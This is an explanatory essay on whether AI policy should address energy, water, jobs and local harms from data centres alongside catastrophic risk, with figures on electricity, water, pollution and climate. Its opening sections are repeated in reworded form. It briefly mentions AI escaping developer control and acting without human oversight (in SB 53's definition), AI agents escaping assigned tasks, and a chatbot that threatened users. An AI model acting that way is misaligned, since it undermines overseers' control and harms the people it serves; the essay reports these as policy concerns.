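# Whether AI policy should cover energy, water, jobs and local effects as well as catastrophic risk

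## The question, the positions and what it means to cover a harm

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree about its scope. Supporters of *narrow scope* want it to concentrate on *catastrophic risk*, the chance that AI causes very large and possibly irreversible harm, for example because someone uses it to build a weapon or because people lose control of it. Supporters of *broad scope* want the same policy to also cover the *wider effects* of building and using AI on energy, water, the climate, neighbourhoods and jobs.

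By 2026 the disagreement had become a practical one in the United States, where state legislatures had begun passing laws on catastrophic risk while residents were fighting data centers. According to *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars by July.

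### Models, data centres and the rules so far

Much of the dispute stems from *compute*, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's numerical parameters on large amounts of data. Running it means answering users' requests, which continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have used compute as a stand-in. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest example. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training.

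A *data centre* is a facility that houses large computer systems and supplies them with power. Data centres existed long before the AI boom, but they have grown. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an article on the environmental website Resilience, reports that the largest data centre of 2010, a single building in Chicago, could draw 0.1 gigawatts, and that some today can draw 2 gigawatts, enough for about 1.6 million homes. The chipmaker Nvidia has announced plans for one a hundred times the size of the Chicago building.

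*Frontier safety policy* means rules that target catastrophic risk from frontier models, such as testing, reporting and limits on development. SB 53 mostly requires reporting. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does if so, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another schedule it specifies, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious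 injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Because the threshold is about fifty casualties, the category is much broader than human extinction, the scenario that critics of a narrow scope usually attack. But it leaves out the wider effects of AI. If a region's households paid an extra billion dollars for electricity, the definition would not apply, because no single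 incident would be responsible and the harm would not fit any of the three types of incident.

New York copied the framework duties in its RAISE Act from California, including the defined term "catastrophic risk" (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A stronger measure was under negotiation in Congress in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

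The wider effects came up at a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025, described in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Over a hundred people spoke against a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and one feared for the area's rural character. Elsewhere, people complain about electricity bills, since utilities sometimes spread the cost of grid upgrades over all their customers. Economists call this an *external cost*, meaning one that falls on people who are not party to the transaction causing it. Resilience also lists air pollution and noise.

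*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work, and it can happen a thousand miles from any data centre. A Howell resident who helps to stop the data centre there keeps the view and the well water, but may still lose a job to a model running in Texas. Some of the wider effects come from a particular building and fall on its neighbours, while others come from the use of AI anywhere, so an argument about one kind may not apply to the other.

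### Four senses of "covering" a harm

Someone who wants AI policy to "cover" water use could be asking for any of four things.

- **Debate.** People discuss the harm alongside catastrophic risk, in the same hearings, reports and news coverage.
- **Law.** Legislators write it into the same statute. *Bundling* is the name for putting several policy aims into one law so that they pass or fail together. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, under which data-centre construction would stop until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, links the aims in this way. (A *moratorium* is a legal halt to an activity until stated conditions are met.)
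- **Public body.** A government gives both problems to one agency, or several governments give both to one summit.
- **Alliance.** Groups that care about different harms campaign together.

A person can consistently want one of these and not another. Andy Masley, a blogger who has spent a year and a half correcting claims about AI's environmental footprint, is also very worried about catastrophic risk. Masley welcomes the shared debate because, at its best, the backlash against data centres invites many more people to think seriously about AI. But Masley does not want safety advocates to join the campaign on its own terms, because they would have to go along with bad statistics and because most of the opponents seem to object to data centres rather than AI. Masley describes these opinions as not very confident. Somebody else might also consistently want one agency to handle both problems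 under two separate statutes.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for broad scope rests on four premises.

1. The wider effects are large enough to need policy.
2. AI policy is the right place for them.
3. They share causes with catastrophic risk.
4. Handling them together gets more done on both.

Few people who hold the position set it out this way. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), written for the US environmental group Food & Water Watch, treats advanced AI as one large threat to the economy, democracy and the planet. The Resilience article moves from AI agents escaping their assigned tasks to energy, water, air and noise within a few paragraphs, and proposes one statute, the Limits to AI Act, to cover them all. Splitting the argument into parts shows where such a case could fail.

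Premise (1) needs to be checked separately for each effect. Understanding AI, for instance, treats electricity demand as a real burden but worries about water as greatly exaggerated.

People tend to skip premise (2). A large effect can need policy without needing *AI* policy. An aluminium smelter also uses a lot of power, and a government can deal with that through its electricity rules without having a policy on aluminium.

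*We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), states premise (3) plainly. It claims that the actors responsible for the harm and the actions needed to reduce it are broadly similar whether one cares about existential harms from AI or other ones.

Premise (4) is a prediction about politics and administration, and it does not depend on (3). According to Understanding AI, a national halt to data-centre building would give local opponents the reprieve they want and give safety advocates, unions and child-protection groups leverage over the legislation that follows. This requires only enough votes, even if the harms have nothing in common. Two harms could also have the same cause and still be easier to deal with separately. A supporter of broad scope can use (1) and (2) alone to argue that AI policy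 should include the wider effects in some form. Arguing that they belong in the same law as catastrophic risk also requires (3) or (4).

The *dilution objection* to broad scope is that adding the wider effects to AI policy reduces action on catastrophic risk. It has three premises.

- (a) Catastrophic risk deserves more effort than the wider effects do.
- (b) Effort is limited.
- (c) Adding the wider effects to AI policy takes effort from catastrophic risk.

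"Effort" here can mean public attention, money, or the time of legislators and officials. Masley's concern is attention. He worries that voters will see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of frontier models. Once a politician has backed a moratorium on data centres, they have already done something about AI, so a later bill to regulate frontier models may look unnecessary.

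I think most of the weight falls on (c).

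## The question, the positions and what it means to cover a harm

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree about what it should cover. Some want it to focus on *catastrophic risk*, the chance that AI causes very large and possibly irreversible harm, for example because someone uses it to build a weapon or because people lose control of it. This view is *narrow scope*. Others want the same policy to also cover AI's *wider effects*, meaning what building and using AI does to energy, water, the climate, neighbourhoods and jobs. This view is *broad scope*.

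By 2026 the disagreement had become a practical one in the United States, where state legislatures had begun passing laws on catastrophic risk while residents were fighting data centers. The Brookings commentary *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that by July local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars.

### Models, data centres and the rules so far

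Much of the dispute stems from *compute*, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's numerical parameters on large amounts of data. Running it means answering users' requests, which continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have used compute as a stand-in. For example, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and any later rounds (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws).

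A *data centre* is a facility that houses large computer systems and supplies them with power. Data centres are much older than the AI boom, but they have grown. According to *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an article on the environmental website Resilience, the largest data centre of 2010, a single building in Chicago, could draw 0.1 gigawatts, and some today can draw 2 gigawatts, enough for about 1.6 million homes. The chipmaker Nvidia has announced plans for one a hundred times the size of the Chicago building.

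*Frontier safety policy* means rules that target catastrophic risk from frontier models, such as testing, reporting and limits on development. SB 53 is mostly about reporting. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does if one is, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another schedule it specifies, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger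 of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The threshold of 50 casualties is far below human extinction, so the legal category is much wider than the scenario that critics of narrow scope usually attack. The definition still leaves out energy, water, jobs and local effects.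 If a region's households paid an extra billion dollars for electricity, for example, it would not apply, because no single incident would be responsible and the model would have done none of the three things.

New York's RAISE Act copies its framework duties from California, including the defined term "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September 2026, Congress was negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would put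 a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

A planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025 illustrates concerns about the wider effects. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes how over a hundred people spoke against a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta. Almost two-thirds of them mentioned water, and one feared for the area's rural character. Elsewhere, people complain about electricity bills, because utilities sometimes spread the cost of grid upgrades over all their customers. Economists call this an *external cost*, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Resilience also lists air pollution and noise among the wider effects.

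*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work, and it can happen far from any data centre. A resident of Howell who helps to stop the data centre there may still lose a job to a model running in Texas. Some of the wider effects therefore come from a particular building and fall on its neighbours, while others come from the use of AI anywhere, and an argument that works for one effect may not apply to another.

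### Four senses of "covering" a harm

Someone who wants AI policy to "cover" water use could be asking for any of four things:

- that people discuss it in the same debate as catastrophic risk, in the same hearings, reports and news coverage;
- that legislators write it into the same law;
- that a government gives it to the same public body, or several governments give it to the same summit;
- that groups who care about it campaign in the same alliance as groups who care about catastrophic risk.

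Putting several policy aims into one law, so that they pass or fail together, is *bundling*. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act comes close to it: construction of data centres would stop until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. (A *moratorium* is a legal halt to an activity until stated conditions are met.)

A person can want one of these things and not another. Andy Masley, a blogger known for correcting claims about AI's environmental footprint, is also very worried about catastrophic risk. Masley welcomes the shared debate because, at its best, the backlash against data centres invites many more people to think seriously about AI. Masley is warier of the alliance, since most of the opponents seem to object to data centres and not to AI, and thinks safety advocates should not repeat the bad statistics behind much of the campaign. These opinions, which Masley holds loosely, are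 consistent. Somebody else could consistently want one agency to handle both problems under two separate statutes.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for broad scope rests on four premises.

1. The wider effects are large enough to need policy.
2. AI policy is the right place for them.
3. They share causes with catastrophic risk.
4. Handling them together gets more done on both.

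Supporters rarely split the argument up this way, although doing so shows where a combined case could fail. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), written for the US environmental group Food & Water Watch, treats advanced AI as a threat to the economy, democracy and the planet together. Kirsten Stade's Resilience article moves from AI agents escaping their assigned tasks to energy, water, air and noise within a few paragraphs, and proposes one statute, the Limits to AI Act, to cover them all.

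Premise (1) needs checking one effect at a time. Understanding AI, for instance, treats electricity demand as a real burden but the worry about water as greatly exaggerated. Premise (2) is easy to overlook. A large effect can need policy without needing *AI* policy. An aluminium smelter, for example, uses a great deal of power, and a government can deal with that through its electricity rules without having a policy on aluminium.

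*We are fighting a shared battle* states premise (3) plainly, claiming that the actors responsible and the actions needed are broadly similar whether or not the harm is existential. The essay is on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good.

Premise (4) is a prediction about politics and administration, and it does not depend on (3). As Understanding AI describes it, a national halt to data-centre building would give local opponents the reprieve they want and would give advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labour rights leverage over the legislation to follow. The halt would need only enough votes, even if the harms had nothing in common. Two harms could also have the same cause and still be easier to deal with separately. Premises (1) and (2) are enough to argue that AI policy should include the wider effects in some form, but arguing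 that they belong in the same law as catastrophic risk also requires (3) or (4).

The *dilution objection* to broad scope is that adding the wider effects to AI policy reduces what governments do about catastrophic risk. It has three premises.

- (a) Catastrophic risk deserves more effort than the wider effects do.
- (b) Effort is limited.
- (c) Adding the wider effects to AI policy takes effort from catastrophic risk.

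"Effort" can mean public attention, money, legislators' time or officials' working hours. Masley's version is about attention. If one candidate wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to avoid catastrophe and another wants to ban data centres, Masley worries that voters will see the second as tougher on AI. Once a politician has backed a data-centre moratorium, the public may feel that somebody has done something about AI, and a later bill to regulate frontier models may look unnecessary.

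The objection depends mostly on (c). Even if (a) and (b) are true, it fails if the wider effects bring in effort that would otherwise never have gone to AI. For example, a person who comes to a meeting about a substation and leaves worried about losing control of AI has added to the total effort.

The opposite of the dilution objection is the *distraction hypothesis*, which holds that talk of catastrophic risk reduces concern about present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are serious but argue that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". Researchers have since tested the hypothesis in survey experiments. Like the dilution objection, it depends on premise (b). Both claims are doubtful if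 concern about AI is not a fixed stock. If it is, both can be true, and the dispute then depends on how to rank the harms.

### How the dispute arose

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the environmental argument early, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They asked whether language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, could be too big, and argued that at the scale the field had reached, environmental impact should be the first consideration. They cited an estimate that the compute for the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. They also objected that climate change was harming people in the Maldives and flooded parts of Sudan, while nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Their remedies were mainly for researchers, whom they urged to report energy use and treat efficiency as a measure of success. They also warned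 of bias in the training data and of readers mistaking fluent text for understanding, but did not raise concerns about models becoming too capable.

Fear of losing control of civilisation drove the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They also asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs", and wanted institutions able to cope with economic disruption. The safety camp's most famous document therefore covered jobs from the start, but not energy or water. Its references included the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

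Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that not everyone has the privilege of ignoring harms already under way. Days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied at greater length in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and that unelected technology leaders should not decide these matters. But they called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary, and wanted regulation to enforce transparency and hold companies accountable for what their products put out. They accused the signatories of neglecting the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Energy, which had come first in the 2021 paper, was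 missing from this list too. The 2023 dispute was about present harms in general, so citing it now in arguments over data centres stretches it somewhat.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged a broad spectrum of urgent risks and explained that the statement was kept short because the most severe ones were hard to voice. The narrow scope was a choice for this one document, and the press release itself called it crucial to address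 the harms that people were already feeling.

Critics replied that the sentence would distract from those harms. Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who had helped write the sentence and collect signatures, answered them in TIME. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they called the choice between the two kinds of harm a false dichotomy because both have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave reliably as their designers intend. For instance, a health system meant to allocate care by need used past spending as a proxy for need and so discriminated against Black patients. Another is competitive pressure with little accountability, which they blamed for Microsoft's hurried release of a chatbot that threatened its users. They proposed four measures to address both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions,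 and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. They also conceded that the work needed for each sometimes differs.

The argument's examples of present harm are discrimination, false accusations of fraud and a misbehaving product. In each, a system did something its makers did not intend, whereas a data centre that draws 2 gigawatts is working as designed. Unreliable behaviour is therefore not a root cause of the harm from data centres, though other parts of the argument do apply to them. Competitive pressure might explain how fast they are built, and oversight of compute would cover the buildings as well as the models.

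### Separate tracks

"Both" is also ambiguous. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, urged governments to develop approaches to existential and near-term risks instead of arguing over limited resources. That advice is compatible with either one law for everything or two separate laws. The second reading is a distinct position, *separate tracks*, which holds that both sets of problems need policy, but through different laws and bodies. Its supporters accept premise (1) and reject (2). They can accept or reject (3), because problems with a shared cause don't have to be covered by the same law, and they doubt (4).

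To some extent, the United States already handles these harms through separate bodies. California's frontier developers report to the Office of Emergency Services under a law that covers only catastrophic risk. Howell township used its zoning powers to impose a six-month moratorium on data centres in November 2025, and the developers of a proposed centre there later withdrew. In Georgia, voters angry about electricity rates elected Democrats to the state's utility commission for the first time in over twenty years.

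Whether separate tracks escape the dilution objection depends on what is scarce. If it is negotiators' time on a single bill or the staff of a single agency, separate tracks protect the work on catastrophic risk. If it is public attention, they may not help, because the two bills in Masley's example were already separate. Masley allows that the public might get both data-centre moratoria and serious regulation of models, but suspects that voters do not think about AI enough for anyone to count on that.

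## How large the effects on energy, water, neighbourhoods and jobs are

The first premise of the case for broad scope is that the wider effects are large enough to need policy. Whether they need it depends on their size and on who pays for them. A company that buys land, chips and electricity at prices that cover the cost of supplying them has a reason to use less of each. It has no such reason to limit external costs, which fall on other people, so a company that pays nothing for the noise of its cooling fans will build closer to houses than it otherwise would.

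Other effects reach people through prices. If data centres bid up the price of electricity, their neighbours pay more, but the owners of power stations receive more. If a chatbot takes over a copywriter's work, the clients gain some of what the copywriter loses. Economists call these *pecuniary* externalities and treat them separately from harms like exhaust fumes, since they move money between people without necessarily reducing the total. The copywriter is still worse off, but the case for policy then rests on fairness and on the cost of finding new work.

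### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has the most widely used figures. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* puts at 28,600 TWh. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world consumption. By November its projection was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

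The November number comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep their pledges. The number would therefore change if policies changed.

Data centres also run email, banking and video streaming, so AI accounts for only part of their electricity use. The IEA tracks "AI-focused" data centres separately. Their consumption rose 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected growth, according to Asianet Newsable's "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (November 2026). Together these figures imply that AI-focused sites used about 190 TWh in 2025, or about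 40% of the data-centre total, and will use close to 60% in 2030. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), written for the German Informatics Society, cites a McKinsey estimate that AI will account for about 70% of data-centre capacity by 2030. The 60% and 70% figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers electricity used in specialised buildings and the second covers capacity used for AI anywhere.

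Individual chatbot questions account for little of the growth in data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. The energy needed per task has also fallen at least tenfold each year in recent years. But video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents that carry out whole tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text, and people are using them more.

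Lists of proposed projects are a poor guide to future demand. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, reports that 140 proposed schemes in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. If they all ran at 70% of that, they would use about 300 TWh a year, well over half of the growth the IEA expects for the whole world by 2030. Most will clearly not be built on that scale. The IEA's own satellite tracking covers larger and firmer projects. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports in its headline that 93 big "AI factories" worldwide have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

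Data centres' share of electricity use also varies widely between countries. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and projected a share of between 6.7% and 12% for 2028. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office.

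### How a data centre can raise other customers' bills

A utility spends most of its money on wires, substations and power stations, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. A regulator lets the utility recover that money from customers over several decades, with a return for its investors, and decides how to divide the cost among households, shops and industry. A new data centre can disturb this arrangement in three ways.

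The most direct effect on electricity bills comes from grid upgrades. Suppose a utility sells 8 TWh a year and a new data centre would add another 2 TWh. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The data centre needs a substation and lines that cost $120 million, and the utility recovers $12 million a year for them. If the regulator spreads that cost over all electricity sold, everyone pays 0.12 cents more per kilowatt-hour, which is $12 a year for a typical household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

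| Who pays for the substation | Data centre, per year | Household, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, in proportion to use | $2.4 million | $12 |
| The data centre alone | $12 million | nothing |
| All remaining customers, after the data centre closes | nothing | $15 |

In the first row, the other customers pay $9.6 million a year, 80% of the cost of equipment they did not need. This is an external cost in the strict sense, and it results from a pricing rule. There is no such cost in the second row, which reflects the idea behind the proposed Ratepayer Protection Act.

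The third row shows the second route, *stranded investment*, meaning equipment that the utility must still pay for after the customer who needed it has gone. Charging the data centre for its own substation does not prevent this unless the contract also obliges the data centre to keep paying if it leaves or uses less than it asked for. This is a real risk because developers often ask for more capacity than they use. The IEA (2026), in the full text of its April report, cites Electric Power Research Institute measurements showing that the very large data centres in the sample used on average 75% of their grid-connected capacity over the year, and smaller shared facilities 57%. A utility has to build for peak use rather than the average, but the IEA adds that peak use is also often well below the design figure.

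The third route is through *capacity prices*. In some regions the grid operator holds an auction that pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. Every winning station receives the same price, so when demand grows faster than new stations can be built, all customers pay more for all the capacity, including the part they were already using. The standard example is PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C. Its auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. For a household that accounts for 2 kilowatts at the peak, the increase is about $176 a year. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, estimated in 2025 that data centres, including ones that PJM only expected, were responsible for $9.3 billion of that auction's $14.7 billion total. This is the best evidence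 that data centres have already raised other people's bills, and it shows that planned ones can do so before they are built.

A new customer can also lower other customers' bills. If the data centre in the example also pays one cent per kilowatt-hour towards the existing grid, the others pay $20 million a year less, which saves the household $25. Even if the regulator spreads the cost of the substation over everyone, the household is still $13 better off. It would lose money if the data centre negotiated a discount and paid less than about half a cent. The IEA compares this to airlines, which can lower their average fares on a route that reliably fills its planes. It expects lower prices where a grid has spare supply and higher ones where supply is tight.

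The American record up to 2024 partly supports the optimistic case. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025), from Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle, found that states with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller price rises between 2019 and 2024. But the study period ended just before the jump in PJM's auction prices, and many of those states had spare capacity. In Virginia, the world's densest data-centre market, the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centres were paying their share under existing rates. But it expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs by 2040, before inflation, because the state would need so many new power stations and lines.

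Measuring the effect in 2026 also requires separating it from the effect of a fuel crisis. The IEA notes that disruption to gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz has raised the cost of generating power in many regions. A bill may therefore have risen this year for reasons unrelated to computing.

### Water

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water on site. They also use water indirectly through their electricity, because most coal, gas and nuclear power stations evaporate water to condense their steam. A data centre that recirculates its cooling water and removes heat with fans uses less water on site but needs more electricity, which increases water use at power stations.

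Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed almost 800 billion more. Articles that give only one figure either leave out most of the water or imply that it was all used on site. Even the total is a small share of national use. Masley, in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), put all US data centres at about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption, with about 0.04% used inside the buildings. Counting everything in Shehabi and colleagues' estimate gives a share nearer 0.5%. The gap comes largely from whether one counts water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams as data centre use.

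Masley's larger complaint is about how journalists present such numbers. What Masley calls perhaps the most influential headline ever written about data centres would naturally lead readers to think that a data centre's daily water use had dried up its neighbours' taps, but the story was about the centre's construction. Other coverage linked data centres to a slowdown in home building in drought-stricken Arizona without giving figures that a reader could check. Masley also found a unit error in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) that made the planned water use of a Google data centre in Chile look about a thousand times too large compared with that of the local population. Hao accepted the correction.

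These corrections hold up, and the argument from national water totals fails. The best evidence against Masley is local, because plentiful water in one region doesn't relieve a shortage in another. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied, as The Oregonian reported. The city had gone to court to keep the figure secret. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two thirds of the data centres built or planned in the United States since 2022 were in areas of high water stress. A water system also has to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when evaporative cooling uses the most water, so even a data centre with a modest annual total can force a town to buy bigger pumps and pipes.

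Such places are not typical. JLARC found that most data centres in Virginia used about as much water as a large office building or less, and that a few used far more. Whether a town is getting a heavy user depends on the cooling system and the local supply, which developers often treat as trade secrets. Researchers have done little to fill the gap. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects, from searches up to the end of 2024, and found that fewer than 5% (at most 26) dealt with water.

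### Air, noise, land and local money

Developers can avoid waiting years for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The IEA reports that gas turbines are available for 85% to 95% of the year, so a 1-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to be as reliable as its customers expect. Power from the less reliable turbines costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial users in Texas or Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States, where it could cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

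On-site gas turbines spare other customers the cost of a substation but expose neighbours to nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI brought in turbines to power its Colossus supercomputer, near the mostly Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity that opposed the project, photographed 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the city's largest industrial source. xAI had relied on a local exemption for temporary equipment. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

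The effect of this on the air people breathe is less certain. TIME cited researchers at the University of Tennessee who found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79%. The city's tests, over a short period in June 2025, found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it checked. But it did not check ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and the area already had a poor ozone record. Long-term measurements at the houses nearest the turbines would be more conclusive than either.

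Noise is a smaller but more common harm. Cooling equipment hums day and night at low frequencies that walls do not block well. JLARC judged that the noise is generally too quiet to damage hearing, and often too quiet to violate local ordinances written for loud parties, but that it affects the well-being of some nearby residents. About a third of Virginia's data centres are near homes.

Data-centre buildings take up little land. Masley estimates that all those in use in 2028 will together cover about as much space as Disney World. That estimate excludes the grounds, power lines and substations, and residents may object to losing the field across the road however small the national total is.

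Data centres also bring revenue and jobs. JLARC found that they supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local government revenue in the five Virginia localities with mature markets. A typical 250,000-square-foot building needs up to 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 permanent staff, so most of the jobs end after about a year and a half. The tax revenue may still do a lot to help a town fund its schools, provided that the town has not given up the tax to attract the project. The state of Virginia gave up $928 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in one year.

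### Climate

*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's November projection, which depends heavily on where companies build. By 2030 the agency expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centres, and coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables would supply about 70% of data centres' electricity. In April the IEA had projected that data centre emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector, and less than 1% of current carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

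The companies' own emissions figures look worse than the global picture. Schön and colleagues note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite its efficiency gains and purchases of renewable power. Evans reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the planet is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Emissions need to fall quickly, and data centres are one of the few large sources growing fast.

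AI might save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. That is 3% of the world's final energy consumption, or about 3,600 TWh, more than three times what data centres are projected to use in 2030. But the IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The 3% saving falls within that range, so it is unclear from these estimates whether AI will raise or lower energy use overall.

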